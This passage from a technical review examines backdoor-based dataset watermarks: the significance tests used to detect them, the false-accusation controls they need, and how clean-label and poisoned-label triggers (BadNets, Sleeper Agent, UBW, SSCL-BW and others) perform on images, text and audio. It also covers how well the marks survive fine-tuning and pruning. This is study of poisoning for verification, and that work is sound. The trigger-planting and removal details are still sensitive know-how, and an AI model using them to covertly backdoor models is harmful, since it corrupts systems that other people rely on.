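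Tang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead of the t-test. The owner subtracts the margin from every shift, ranks the results by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If that sum is much more than half the sum of all the ranks, the test result is positive. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does require independent queries, so their stated reason for choosing it, that it doesn't need independent and identically distributed observations, is wrong.

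When a model returns only a label, Li and colleagues apply a Wilcoxon test to the predicted class numbers. The test treats differences between these arbitrary numbers as distances, so if "dog" is class 5, a prediction of class 3 counts as two steps away and a prediction of class 9 as four. They advise owners to pick a target class numbered near the middle, and warn that the test may otherwise miss a marked model whose trigger success rate isn't high enough. The label-only test is also much weaker than the test on probabilities. For a ResNet trained on marked ImageNet data with the solid line trigger, the p-value was 10⁻⁵⁴ with probabilities and 0.014 with labels alone. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) nevertheless describes the probability and label-only tests, at the 5% level, as the usual procedure.

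### Counting hits

With labels alone, an owner can simply count hits, meaning triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. If an unmarked model gives a hit with probability q and the n queries are independent, the probability of k or more hits is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n−j), summed over j from k to n

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) uses this kind of calculation to check whether a company has deleted someone's data from a model. The owner first finds the smallest k that keeps the false-alarm rate below the chosen level, then replaces q with the trigger success rate on a marked model to calculate the verification power.

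With 100 queries, a base rate q of 5% and a significance level of 1%, the owner needs at least 12 hits. An unmarked model gives 11 or more hits 1.15% of the time, but 12 or more only 0.43% of the time.

| Trigger success rate on the marked model | Expected hits in 100 queries | Verification power |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | effectively 100% |
| 30% | 30 | over 99.99% |
| 6% | 6 | 1.7% |

So in this test a trigger that works 98% of the time has practically no advantage over one that works 30% of the time, which is about how often the Sleeper Agent marks succeeded when the user's network differed from the single surrogate. A 6% trigger is nearly useless here, and the test would need roughly 6,600 queries to detect it with 90% power. Even then the owner would have to know the base rate very precisely, because if unmarked models gave hits 6% of the time rather than 5%, the same test would produce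 a false accusation in 90% of cases.

The base rate matters with 100 queries too. If it is 10%, an unmarked model reaches 12 hits in about 30% of tests, instead of 0.43%. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022) set the base rate at 1/K in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, which is the rate of random guessing among K classes. With 30 queries and a 5% significance level, the success rate must then exceed 23.3% for ten classes, 14.1% for 30 and 10.7% for 100. They say that unmarked models score far below 1/K. This is plausible because a ten-class model with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of images, and if these errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class gets less than 1%.

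Hu and colleagues used mislabelled marks, and some of their triggers were weak. For one of five target classes on CIFAR-10, the success rate was only 26.6%. That is just above the threshold, so the test doesn't have much power. The owner needs eight hits in 30 queries, and a trigger with a true success rate of 26.6% produces that many only about 57% of the time.

For some triggers, 1/K may be too low a base rate. *Hide in Plain Sight* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same 30-query test to a clean-label mark. They optimise the trigger until it makes a surrogate model assign images of one class to another, and they strengthen it at test time, for example threefold. A pattern that fools one network often fools others, so a model that never saw the marked data might react to the trigger too. An owner with such a trigger has to measure the base rate on unmarked models.

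The base rate may be above zero even if that measurement finds no hits. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which concerns fingerprints in language models, therefore calculates an upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate for each of three base models and uses the largest. The resulting rule requires 22 hits in 100 responses.

### What a margin costs

Without a margin, an owner who sends enough queries will eventually get a positive result from any real effect, however small. The margin prevents this by setting a minimum size for the effect. It also raises the success rate that a trigger needs, as Li and colleagues show in the 2022 paper. They treat each triggered query as a hit or a miss and assume that plain images give the target class a probability below β. With a measured success rate W, the test is positive if

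√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t₁₋α · √(W − W²)

where t₁₋α is the critical value of t, about 1.66 for 100 queries at the 5% level. Take a 30% trigger and a margin of 0.25, and let β be zero. The t-value is then 9.95 × 0.05 / 0.458, or 1.09, and the test fails. The same trigger was almost certain to pass when the owner only had to beat a 5% base rate.

More queries help a weak trigger pass, but only up to a point. A measured rate of 30% passes with about 230 queries. But a trigger whose true rate is 30% will measure below that in about half of all tests, so 90% power takes around 700 queries. If β is 0.05 instead of zero, the base rate and the margin together equal 30%, and no number of queries is enough.

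*Holmes* (2025), a paper on verifying model ownership, gives an equivalent inequality solved for the success rate. The table uses it at the 5% significance level.

| Base rate plus margin (β + τ) | Measured success rate needed, 30 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23.3% | 16.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.20 | 35.1% | 27.4% | 22.2% |
| 0.25 | 40.5% | 32.8% | 27.3% |

The first entry is also Hu and colleagues' threshold for ten classes, because the formula gives the same result for a base rate of 0.10 with no margin as for a margin of 0.10 with no base rate.

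The success rate is only a rough guide to how much a trigger raises the target class's probability. A faint line trigger on ImageNet succeeded on 82.77% of images but raised the target's probability by only 0.72 on average. A trigger can also shift the probability substantially without succeeding. If it raises "dog" from 0.01 to 0.40 while "cat" stays ahead at 0.55, the shift is 0.39, but the model still predicts "cat" and the image doesn't count as a success. An owner who can see probabilities should therefore use them, particularly with a weak trigger.

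The same margin is much stricter in a Wilcoxon test than in a t-test. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the trigger either raises the probability from 0 to 1 or does nothing. After subtracting the margin, the images that react score 0.9 and the rest score −0.1. The reacting images take the highest ranks, and if they make up a fraction p of the queries, their share of the rank total is close to p(2 − p). To pass the test, that share must exceed one half, which requires p to be above 1 − √½, or about 29%. With enough queries, a t-test could pass with just over 10%. Real responses are less clear-cut. For some triggers with success rates below 29%, Tang and colleagues got positive results in more than half of their tests, presumably because the trigger also raised the target class's probability on images where the model still predicted another class.

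A weak clean-label trigger can be enough to pass the test, but the owner can't tell from the success rate alone. A trigger with a 30% success rate passes easily in one published set-up and fails in another. This gives an owner a motive to choose the margin after seeing the results, which would make the significance level meaningless. The owner should fix the margin and the number of queries in advance, based on how unmarked models behave. *LiteGuard* (2026), on fingerprinting models, describes how a stricter threshold makes accidental matches less likely but the test less sensitive.

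### What the p-value leaves out

For the poisoned-label version of their untargeted watermark, Li and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻³⁶ on CIFAR-10. The calculation holds the model and trigger fixed and treats only the choice of the 100 test images as random. If the trigger lowered this model's probability for the true class by only 0.25 on average, the owner would almost never draw 100 images with falls as large and consistent as these. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that the model reacts to the trigger, but it is not the chance of a false accusation, because the calculation doesn't measure how often models react for reasons other than training on the watermarked dataset.

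The p-values are so small largely because the shift varies little from query to query. With a mean shift of 0.98, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, 100 queries give a t-value of 78 and a p-value of around 10⁻⁹⁰. If one unmarked model in a thousand also reacted to the trigger, perhaps because its training data contained a similar pattern, the owner would get a similarly small p-value from that model. The probability of falsely accusing an unmarked model would then be about one in a thousand, and more queries wouldn't lower it.

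In the same paper, Li and colleagues took a model trained on data with their clean-label untargeted mark and tested it with an unrelated trigger. The test should have given a negative result, but the p-value was small because the unrelated trigger also lowered the probability of the true class, by 0.187 on average.

| Margin τ | p-value with an unrelated trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁵ |
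| 0.10 | 0.0049 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 |

At a margin of 0.10, the owner would have claimed a mark that wasn't there, with a p-value well below 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the untargeted design and give it as their reason for including a margin. More queries would make the problem worse. The p-values imply a standard deviation of about 0.33. If that and the average shift stayed the same, raising the number of queries from 100 to 400 would lower the p-value at a margin of 0.15 from 0.13 to about 0.01, and the test would then falsely detect a mark.

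The owner wants to reject the hypothesis that the developer did not use the dataset, but the t-test rejects a hypothesis about the size of a shift. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises a related problem. In a laboratory, researchers control how the data are generated and can train models with and without the data in question. For a commercial model such as ChatGPT, it is much less clear what else the developer would have collected without that data, or how the resulting model would have behaved.

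### The controls an owner needs

The best substitute is to run the whole test on cases where the correct answer is known to be negative. Both 2022 papers by Li and colleagues include two such controls: an unmarked model tested with the real trigger, and a marked model tested with an unrelated trigger. The results are mostly reassuring at the margins used, but each control covers too few models and triggers to estimate a small false-accusation rate.

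Repeating the test on the same model doesn't solve this. Tang and colleagues ran their test 100 times with 200 images each and got no positives from unmarked models, but 100 samples of images from one model are still one model. If n independent unmarked models all test negative, the upper limit on the false-accusation rate, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*SHield* (2026), a watermarking method for digital models of moving scenes, had no false positives in 1,600 trials on 80 models from 16 scenes. The upper limit on its false-positive rate depends heavily on what n counts. It is 0.19% if n is the number of trials, all treated as independent, 3.68% if n is the number of models, and 17.07% if n is the number of scenes. By the same formula, a dataset owner would need negative results from 299 unmarked models, with no positives, to put the limit below 1%.

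Training 299 models is feasible for CIFAR-10 but takes a lot of compute for ImageNet. The owner can use less compute by taking models that other people released before the marked data was published, since those can't have learned the mark. These models should resemble the suspect model in task and architecture, and models that share a pretrained network are not fully independent.

Unrelated triggers take even less work, because the owner can try them on the suspect model itself. With 99 unrelated triggers, the owner can check whether the real one produces the largest shift of all 100. If the owner picked the real trigger at random from the same pool, it would rank first only 1% of the time on a model that never learned it. Unlike the t-test, this control accounts for a suspect model that is unusually sensitive to patches of any kind. It doesn't work for a trigger that the owner has optimised,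 unless the owner optimised the other 99 in the same way.

Few studies run large-scale controls. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) comes closer than most, although it tests watermarks in models rather than datasets. It reports 36,000 negative trials for each of four datasets, using both unmarked models and marked models with unrelated keys. For ten classes, the rule required 11 matches out of 50, giving an expected false-positive rate of 0.935%. The measured rates on the two ten-class datasets were 0.925% and 0.966%. Most backdoor watermarks for datasets have no comparable check. *Data Taggants* (2025), which proposes a method without backdoors, criticises earlier approaches for lacking a guarantee against false positives.

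### Training a second model to read weak triggers

An owner could also replace the fixed test with one learned from examples. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors* (*Applied Intelligence*, 2025) starts from the premise that defences usually detect invisible triggers that have a high success rate but miss those with a low one. The method therefore uses weak triggers and trains a second model, the verifier, to recognise their effects. A watermarked model returns one list of class probabilities for a clean image and another for its watermarked version, and the verifier receives the difference between the two. It can use changes in all the classes, whereas the t-test uses only one. The average verification success rate was 94.61% over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

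A verifier can plausibly extract more evidence from a weak trigger, but the reported success rate means little without a false-accusation rate, because a verifier that always answered "yes" would score 100% on marked models. The abstract gives no false-accusation rate, and it mentions only watermarked models as the source of the verifier's training and test pairs. If the verifier was not trained on unmarked models' responses to the trigger, it may have learned only to detect that the trigger changes the output. A trigger can also change an unmarked model's output, as the unrelated trigger did above.

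The missing false-accusation rate strongly affects how far an owner can trust an accusation. Suppose one in ten of the models an owner tests was trained on the data, and take 94.61% as the share of those that the verifier catches. With a false-accusation rate of 1%, about 91% of the accusations would be correct. At 5% this falls to 68%, and at 20% to 34%. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), on verifying the ownership of image generators, reports a more informative measure, the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate of 0.1% or 0.01%. A weak-trigger verifier needs the same kind of result, measured on unmarked models with architectures that were not used to train it.

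## Training experiments that compare both label types on the same data

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the data, networks and marking rates differ. The fullest comparison on common data is from 2022, when Li and colleagues, in their work on untargeted watermarks, trained models on data with seven kinds of mark, four with wrong labels and three with correct ones. In most cases, the poisoned-label marks were stronger and the models trained on them had higher benign accuracy. Part of that gap comes from the experimental setup, and some of the published rates probably don't measure what they appear to. The results still matter because later papers, such as *HoneyImage* (2025) and *X-Mark*, use the untargeted marks as baselines.

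### Two untargeted marks

If a model is trained on data with a targeted mark, anyone who knows the trigger can push its predictions towards one particular class. Li and colleagues built two marks, one clean-label and one poisoned-label, intended to spread the wrong predictions for triggered images across different classes instead.

In UBW-P, the poisoned-label version, the owner stamps the trigger on randomly chosen images and gives each one a label drawn at random from all K classes. These labels follow no pattern, so the model minimises its loss by giving every class the same probability whenever the trigger is present. Even with a perfectly learned watermark, about one triggered image in K should therefore still be classified correctly, so the expected success rate is near 90% for ten classes and 98% for 50.

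UBW-C keeps the correct labels, so the randomness has to come from the pixels. The owner solves a problem with two levels:

maximise over θ: Σ over marked images of [ L(f(G(x; θ); w\*), y) + λ · H(f(G(x; θ); w\*)) ]

where w\* is the w that minimises Σ over the published dataset of L(f(x; w), y)

In the lower line, the user trains a model f with parameters w on the published data. In the upper line, the owner adjusts the parameters θ of the image generator G. The loss L is large when the trained model misclassifies an altered image. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p log p over the classes, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches log K when all K classes are equally likely. The weight λ was 2 in the main experiments.

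The owner wants the predicted classes to vary across many images of the same class, such as cats. Measuring that spread requires counting predicted classes, which provides no gradient, but the entropy of each single prediction does have one. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of the predictions for cats can't exceed the entropy of their average prediction, as Li and colleagues prove in a supplement. Making each prediction less certain therefore raises the minimum spread across the class. The two terms of the objective conflict slightly, since a completely undecided model still guesses right one time in K, where K is the number of classes.

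The owner solves this approximately by matching gradients, as in Sleeper Agent, and the trigger never appears in the published images. On CIFAR-10 the owner alternates five times between training a surrogate for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and adjusting the alterations for 40 steps. The formula printed for adjusting the alterations seems to have the wrong sign. It favors alterations whose training gradient agrees with the gradient of the error on triggered images, so training on them would reduce that error instead of increasing it.

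UBW-C's headline success rates also depend on computing the gradient for triggered images from a single source class. When Li and colleagues used all classes, success fell from 89.8% to 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.0% to 42.0% on ImageNet.

### Seven marks on two datasets

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Each ImageNet class had 500 training images and 50 test images, all shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Every model was a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs. The marking rate was 10% of the whole dataset, except for the label-consistent attack on ImageNet, which could mark only 2%.

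The table gives two success rates for each mark, one for all triggered test images and one for only those the model classifies correctly without the trigger.

| Mark | Labels | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: success, all / correctly classified (%) | ImageNet: benign accuracy (%) | ImageNet: success, all / correctly classified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.53 | – | 67.30 | – |
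| BadNets | wrong | 91.52 | 100 / 100 | 65.64 | 100 / 100 |
| Blended | wrong | 91.61 | 100 / 100 | 65.28 | 88.00 / 85.37 |
| WaNet | wrong | 90.48 | 95.50 / 95.33 | 62.56 | 78.00 / 73.17 |
| UBW-P | wrong | 90.59 | 92.30 / 92.51 | 62.60 | 82.00 / 82.61 |
| Label-consistent | correct | 82.94 | 96.00 / 95.80 | 62.36 | 30.00 / 2.78 |
| Sleeper Agent | correct | 86.06 | 70.60 / 54.46 | 56.92 | 6.00 / 2.31 |
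| UBW-C | correct | 86.99 | 89.80 / 87.56 | 59.64 | 74.00 / 60.00 |

Two of the three clean-label marks are about as strong as the poisoned-label ones on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both targeted clean-label marks nearly fail, while every poisoned-label mark still works on most images. UBW-C is the only clean-label mark that works well on both datasets, perhaps because it has the easier task of making the model choose any wrong class rather than a specific one.

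The clean-label marks also reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points with wrong labels and by 5.5 to 9.6 points with correct ones. On ImageNet, it fell by 1.7 to 4.7 points with wrong labels and by 4.9 to 10.4 points with correct ones.

Li and colleagues report no error bars and warn that UBW-C's results vary considerably between random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. With three trigger patterns on CIFAR-10, UBW-C's success ranged from 81% to 91%, and enlarging the trigger from size 4 to size 12 raised it from 71% to 98%. For the smallest trigger, the published success rates are 4.38% of all images and 15% of the correctly classified ones. At least one of these must be wrong, because the model classifies about 87% of images correctly, and 15% of those would be 13% of all images.

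### What the ImageNet rates count

The ImageNet success rates seem to come from only the 50 test images of the source class, since every rate computed over all tested images is a multiple of 2%. If so, Sleeper Agent's 6% would be three images. The 82% for UBW-P and 74% for UBW-C would be 41 and 37 images, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The 30% label-consistent success rate probably counts any wrong answer, not only answers in the target class. Thirty percent of 50 images is 15, and 2.78% is one image in 36, so the model apparently classified 36 of the 50 correctly without the trigger, and the trigger succeeded on one of them. The other 14 successes must then be the 14 images that the model already got wrong. The trigger is unlikely to have moved all 14 to the target class but only one of the other 36. The rates for Blended and WaNet fit the same pattern, with nine images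 already wrong and all nine counted as successes.

If this is right, the label-consistent mark had almost no effect on ImageNet, and its 30% is mostly the model's ordinary error rate. Sleeper Agent's rate seems to measure something else, because a model with 57% benign accuracy would normally misclassify far more than 6% of the images. The second success rate is safer to compare, although it also counts any error for the untargeted marks.

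Sleeper Agent also did much worse here than in the original tests by Souri and colleagues, where it reached 85% on CIFAR-10 with only 1% of the dataset marked, and 44% on ImageNet with 0.05%. Marking 10% of the ImageNet subset means marking 2,500 images, but the target class has only 500, so most of the marks must have gone into other classes. This may be one reason for the gap, because Sleeper Agent is weaker when its marks are spread over all classes. The choice of classes may also have contributed, since the 2022 comparison used a single source-target pair, while the original tests averaged over randomly chosen pairs and found large differences between them.

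### Verification with each kind of label

Li and colleagues ran their verification test with a margin of 0.25. They used 100 images for CIFAR-10 but only 30 for ImageNet, because its source class had so few test images. The table gives the average drop in the true class's probability, with the p-value in brackets where the test should be positive.

| Model and trigger | UBW-P, CIFAR-10 | UBW-C, CIFAR-10 | UBW-P, ImageNet | UBW-C, ImageNet |
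|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model, real trigger | 0.757 (10⁻³⁶) | 0.612 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.800 (10⁻¹⁰) | 0.484 (0.0032) |
| Marked model, unrelated trigger | −0.027 | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.059 |
| Unmarked model, real trigger | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.136 |

All four marked models test positive and all eight controls test negative, but the clean-label mark, UBW-C, leaves the owner less room for error in setting the margin. On CIFAR-10, the real trigger has a smaller effect with UBW-C than with UBW-P, and the unrelated trigger has a larger one. The difference between the two triggers' effects is 0.78 for UBW-P and 0.42 for UBW-C. With UBW-C, the chosen margin of 0.25 is only 0.06 above the effect of the unrelated trigger.

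On ImageNet, the largest false response to the clean-label mark came from the unmarked model, whose probability for the true class fell by 0.136. Some fall is expected from any model because a visible patch can hide part of a small image.

The p-value of 0.0032 is small enough for a positive result, but a different sample of images would give a different value. It implies that the fall in probability had a standard deviation of about 0.43 across images. If the true average fall is 0.484, another 30 images from the same distribution would give a positive result at the 5% level about nine times in ten. An owner would do better to collect more test images than ImageNet provides for one class. On CIFAR-10, where more images were available, UBW-C reached a p-value of about 10⁻³ with 20 images and 10⁻¹⁶ with 120.

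UBW-C also transfers fairly well to other networks. Marks made with ResNet-18 as the surrogate succeeded on 78.9% of images for ResNet-34, 75.8% for VGG-16 and 74.3% for VGG-19. Sleeper Agent reached only about 30% in a similar test with one surrogate. This difference again suggests that causing any error is easier than causing the model to predict a chosen wrong class, although the two tests used different marking rates.

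### When a whole class carries the mark

A simpler explanation than correct labels for the label-consistent attack's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is that the marking rate was too high. Each class holds 10% of the images, so at a rate of 10% the owner marked every image in the target class. Tsipras and colleagues saw accuracy suffer only in that case, because the model no longer recognised the class without the trigger.

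Li and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, so this explanation is an inference, but the size of the loss supports it. A model with 92.53% accuracy would lose about 9.3 points if it stopped recognising one of ten equally common classes, and the measured loss was 9.6 points.

Other experiments show the same jump. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes to images of the target class. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), a CIFAR-10 model had a benign accuracy of 93.29% when SIG marked 5% of the dataset, or half the target class. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), benign accuracy was 84.48% when SIG marked 10%, the whole class. The same type of network in that paper stayed above 91% with each of several poisoned-label marks. For the label-consistent attack,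 *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports 99% accuracy on a sample of clean training images at a 5% marking rate and 92% at 10%.

The one contrary result comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), where benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near 87% even with plain triggers on correctly labelled images at a stated rate of 10%. Marking a whole class may do less damage when the images are otherwise unaltered and the model can still learn from them.

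That explanation doesn't account for the other results. On ImageNet, the label-consistent attack again marked its whole target class, but losing one class out of 50 would lower accuracy by about 1.3 points, and accuracy fell by 4.9. UBW-C, which can mark images from any class, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10. It marks the images with the largest gradients, which are mostly the hard ones, and a model may need those to learn the boundaries between classes. The marking rate probably matters too. Sleeper Agent selects images in the same way, and in its original tests, with 1% of the dataset marked, it lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points. Li and colleagues found that benign accuracy fell as they marked more images and that both untargeted marks already worked well at 3%. An owner has little reason to mark 10%, so the table probably overstates how much accuracy a careful clean-label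 owner would lose.

The 2% cap on the label-consistent attack is a different sort of confound. It makes the comparison with 10% an unfair test of how well the method teaches a trigger, but a dataset owner with 50 classes would face the same limit.

Zeng and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the effect of labels alone. Using the BadNets and Blended triggers, they marked 25 CIFAR-10 images (0.05% of the dataset) and varied only whether the marked images had wrong labels or came from the target class with correct ones. Averaged over three runs, the trigger success rate was more than 76% lower with correct labels. This leaves little doubt that models learn a plain trigger much faster from mislabelled images. However, their own optimised clean-label attack did about as well as the mislabelled triggers in the same test, so the result for plain triggers doesn't show how methods designed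 for clean labels would compare.

### A different alteration for every image

Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *SSCL-BW*, try to make a targeted clean-label mark that also works on ImageNet. They train a generator, a U-Net that takes an image and returns a slightly altered copy, so that no two images carry the same pattern. The generator learns by minimising the sum of three losses:

L = a · L_target + b · L_non-target + c · L_similarity

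If the target class is "dog", L_target is small when a classifier trained on clean data classifies an altered dog image as the class it had ranked least likely. This makes the dog hard to recognise, as in the label-consistent attack. L_non-target is small when the same classifier labels an altered cat image "dog", which prepares the generator for verification. L_similarity measures how different the altered image looks from the original, using LPIPS, which compares the two images' features in a neural network. The three losses had weights of 1, 1 and 10. A separate limit caps how far any pixel can change.

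The owner publishes altered pictures of dogs labeled "dog". To test a suspect model, the owner runs new pictures of cats and ships through the generator and checks whether the model's probability for "dog" rises.

| Dataset | Benign accuracy (%) | Trigger success rate (%) | Average rise in target probability | p-value, margin 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.78 | 97.86 | 0.964 | 10⁻⁶⁸ |
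| ImageNet (50 classes) | 62.47 | 82.75 | 0.988 | 10⁻¹²⁸ |
| MNIST | 98.69 | 98.20 | 0.867 | 10⁻³⁶ |

SSCL-BW's reported results close most of the gap between clean-label and poisoned-label marks, but its ImageNet figures are inconsistent. Its success rate on ImageNet is far above that of the other targeted clean-label methods and close to Blended's 88%. If 17.25% of the altered images fail to reach the target class, the probability of that class is at most 0.5 for each of them, so its average rise over all images can't exceed 0.914. The reported rise of 0.988 must come from a different model or an easier set of images.

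It is also unclear whether the 10% marking rate that Wang and colleagues state refers to the target class or the whole dataset. They say that they alter only part of the target class, but 10% of the whole dataset would be the entire target class on CIFAR-10 and five times as many images as the class contains in the ImageNet subset. If they mean 10% of the target class, the mark is much more efficient than any other in the comparison, but if they mean the whole dataset, the CIFAR-10 model has the same problem as the label-consistent model.

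*SSCL-BW* doesn't confirm the 2022 results either, because its baseline figures were evidently copied from Li and colleagues. All of its CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures for the unmarked models and seven watermarks match theirs to the last digit, and separate runs would not agree this closely because training involves randomness. The 2022 models were also trained differently, using stochastic gradient descent for 200 epochs, while Wang and colleagues used Adam, another optimiser, and simulated a user who fine-tunes a pretrained model. The drop from 92.53% to 86.78% on CIFAR-10 therefore combines the effects of the mark and the training procedure.

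In new baseline results on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the poisoned-label attacks BadNets, Blended and WaNet succeeded on 97% to 99% of the images. The clean-label attacks did much worse, with the label-consistent attack succeeding on 12.8% and Sleeper Agent on 15.7%. For targeted marks, the advantage of wrong labels is therefore as clear on the simplest dataset as on ImageNet.

#### A measure that doesn't suit untargeted marks

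UBW-P's score of only 20.4% on MNIST is a poor measure of its strength. Wang and colleagues define success as the share of altered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, but UBW-P is untargeted, so it has no target class. If it worked perfectly and spread the images evenly across ten classes, about 10% would land in any given class. The 92.3% for UBW-P on CIFAR-10, in the same column of their results, is an error rate instead.

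A similar mismatch may explain why *X-Mark* reports only 22.45% for UBW-P on chest X-rays, which it attributes to the mark being untargeted. UBW-C's 82.75% on MNIST is harder to explain because, if the definition applies, more than four fifths of the predictions went to one class even though the mark is meant to scatter them. The number is identical to SSCL-BW's own rate on ImageNet, so it could be a copying error.

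#### Why unmarked models don't react

The loss for non-target images trains the generator to alter cat images so that a clean classifier labels them as dogs. Tsipras and colleagues note that such perturbations often fool other networks too, so an unmarked model should classify at least some of the altered cat images as dogs.

This hardly happens in the reported controls, where the target probability for unmarked models changed by −0.04 on CIFAR-10, 0.006 on ImageNet and 0.10 on MNIST. Wang and colleagues don't discuss why. Perhaps the alterations are too faint, and too closely fitted to one classifier, to carry over to other models. If so, a marked model must be reacting to something else, such as a trace that the generator leaves in every image. It can't simply be repeating what it learned from the altered dog images, because the generator pushes those away from "dog" and pushes the cat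 images towards it.

A less favourable explanation is also possible. *SSCL-BW* uses the same symbol for the classifier that trains the generator and for the pretrained model that the simulated user starts from. If they are the same network, the generator's altered images could fool it before it was trained on any marked data, and a high success rate after fine-tuning would prove little. Fine-tuning that network on the unmarked dataset and counting how many altered cats it classifies as "dog" would test this. Wang and colleagues also made marks with each of four networks and trained each of the others on them. Success stayed high, but every model in these tests was trained on marked data, so they don't settle the matter. To use this method, an owner would need the success rate on many unmarked models, including some that started from the same pretrained network as the suspect model.

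### After fine-tuning and pruning

A user who suspects a watermark may try to remove it after training. Both studies tested two common removal methods, fine-tuning and pruning, on CIFAR-10. In fine-tuning, the user trains the model further on clean images, here 10% of the training set. In pruning, the user deletes parts of the network that clean images hardly activate, hoping that the backdoor depends on them.

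After Li and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers for 100 epochs, both untargeted marks still succeeded on more than 55% of images. That should be enough for verification, since a test with 100 queries and a margin of 0.25 requires a success rate of about 33%. SSCL-BW's success rate stayed above 92% after up to 100 epochs of fine-tuning. The comparison slightly favours the untargeted marks, because any ordinary error can count as an untargeted success, while a targeted success requires the model to predict the target class.

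This difference matters when a model is pruned. Li and colleagues report that the success rates of both untargeted marks stayed above 50% even after heavy pruning, when benign accuracy was already low. But a badly damaged model gets many images wrong with or without a trigger. The success rate of UBW-C rose for a while as pruning went on. They suggest this may be because the mark is untargeted and differs for each image, but ordinary errors could also produce the rise. The result for SSCL-BW is easier to interpret. With less than 80% of the units pruned, the model still assigned more than 80% of altered images to the target class. Beyond that point benign accuracy collapsed, so further pruning would ruin the model for the user.

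Two stronger repair methods separate the label types more clearly. Both include a fine-tuning stage: mode connectivity repair (MCR) and neural attention distillation (NAD).

| Repair | UBW-P: benign accuracy (%) | UBW-C: benign accuracy (%) | UBW-P: success (%) | UBW-C: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.59 | 86.99 | 92.30 | 89.80 |
| MCR | 88.17 | 86.15 | 96.20 | 79.10 |
| NAD | 67.98 | 77.13 | 99.40 | 36.00 |

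Both marks survive MCR. The poisoned-label mark also survives NAD, but the clean-label mark probably does not. After NAD, the model gets about 23% of ordinary images wrong. If those are among the 36% that count as successes, the trigger changes the answer on only about 17% of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly, which is too few to pass with a margin of 0.25. NAD also lowers accuracy by almost ten points, which might be acceptable to someone who wants to hide the use of a dataset but not to someone who needs the best model.

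All of these tests used models with a stated marking rate of 10%. Marks at a lower rate might behave differently, and they are not necessarily easier to remove. In *BackdoorBench*, fine-tuning changed a model with label-consistent marks much less at 5% than at 10%. At 5%, the model already fitted the clean images almost perfectly, so further training on them changed little.

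## Training experiments on text, audio, medical images and unlabelled images

Most of the training experiments so far used small photographs with one label each. Clean-label marks seem easier to plant in text, spoken digits and chest X-rays than in photographs, but on X-rays, a model trained without the marks also reacts to the trigger. With unlabelled images, the owner has no labels to keep or change, and the strength of the mark depends heavily on the method and on how the user trains.

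### One method for text, images and sound

In 2023, Tang and colleagues adapted the label-consistent attack to text and audio as well as images. The attack makes examples of the target class hard to recognise before adding the trigger. For images and audio, it does this with an adversarial perturbation that changes each pixel or point of the sound wave by no more than a set amount.

The owner can't change a word by a small amount, so text needs a different search. At each position in a sentence, the owner tries replacing the word with a synonym or inserting an extra word before it, and keeps the edit that misleads the surrogate model most. The owner then applies these edits one at a time, strongest first, until the surrogate's answer changes. A second network checks that the edited sentence stays close in meaning to the original.

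One reviewer in SST-2, a set of short film reviews, writes that some actors are so charismatic that anyone would be "happy to listen to them reading the phone book". The search inserts "female" before "actors" and changes "happy" to "cheery", which switches the surrogate model's prediction from positive to negative. The owner keeps the positive label and adds either a word trigger, so that the review ends in "the phone book focusing", or a tense trigger, so that the actors "will have been having so much charisma".

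The label is still right, but a careful reader would notice the odd English. In another example, the search replaces "probably" with "approximately", so the text describes a film as "approximately more because of influence than anything else". The image trigger is a coloured patch or a faint mosaic, and the audio trigger is a short impulse at the start of the recording.

The table shows the trigger success rate, followed by the share of verification tests that were positive. Each test used 200 inputs and a margin of 0.1.

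| Data and trigger | Examples in 1% of the target class | 1% of class marked (%) | 5% of class marked (%) | 10% of class marked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | under 50 | 90.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 | – |
| SST-2, tense | under 50 | 85.0 / 100 | 95.2 / 100 | – |
| AudioMNIST (spoken digits), impulse | 30 or fewer | 88.9 / 100 | 98.7 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 50 | 46.9 / 97.6 | 60.0 / 100 | 88.3 / 100 |
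| TinyImageNet, patch | 5 | 11.8 / 0 | 28.6 / 56.5 | 52.2 / 100 |
| Caltech (257 classes), patch | 1 | 10.3 / 0 | 26.0 / 60.5 | 50.3 / 100 |

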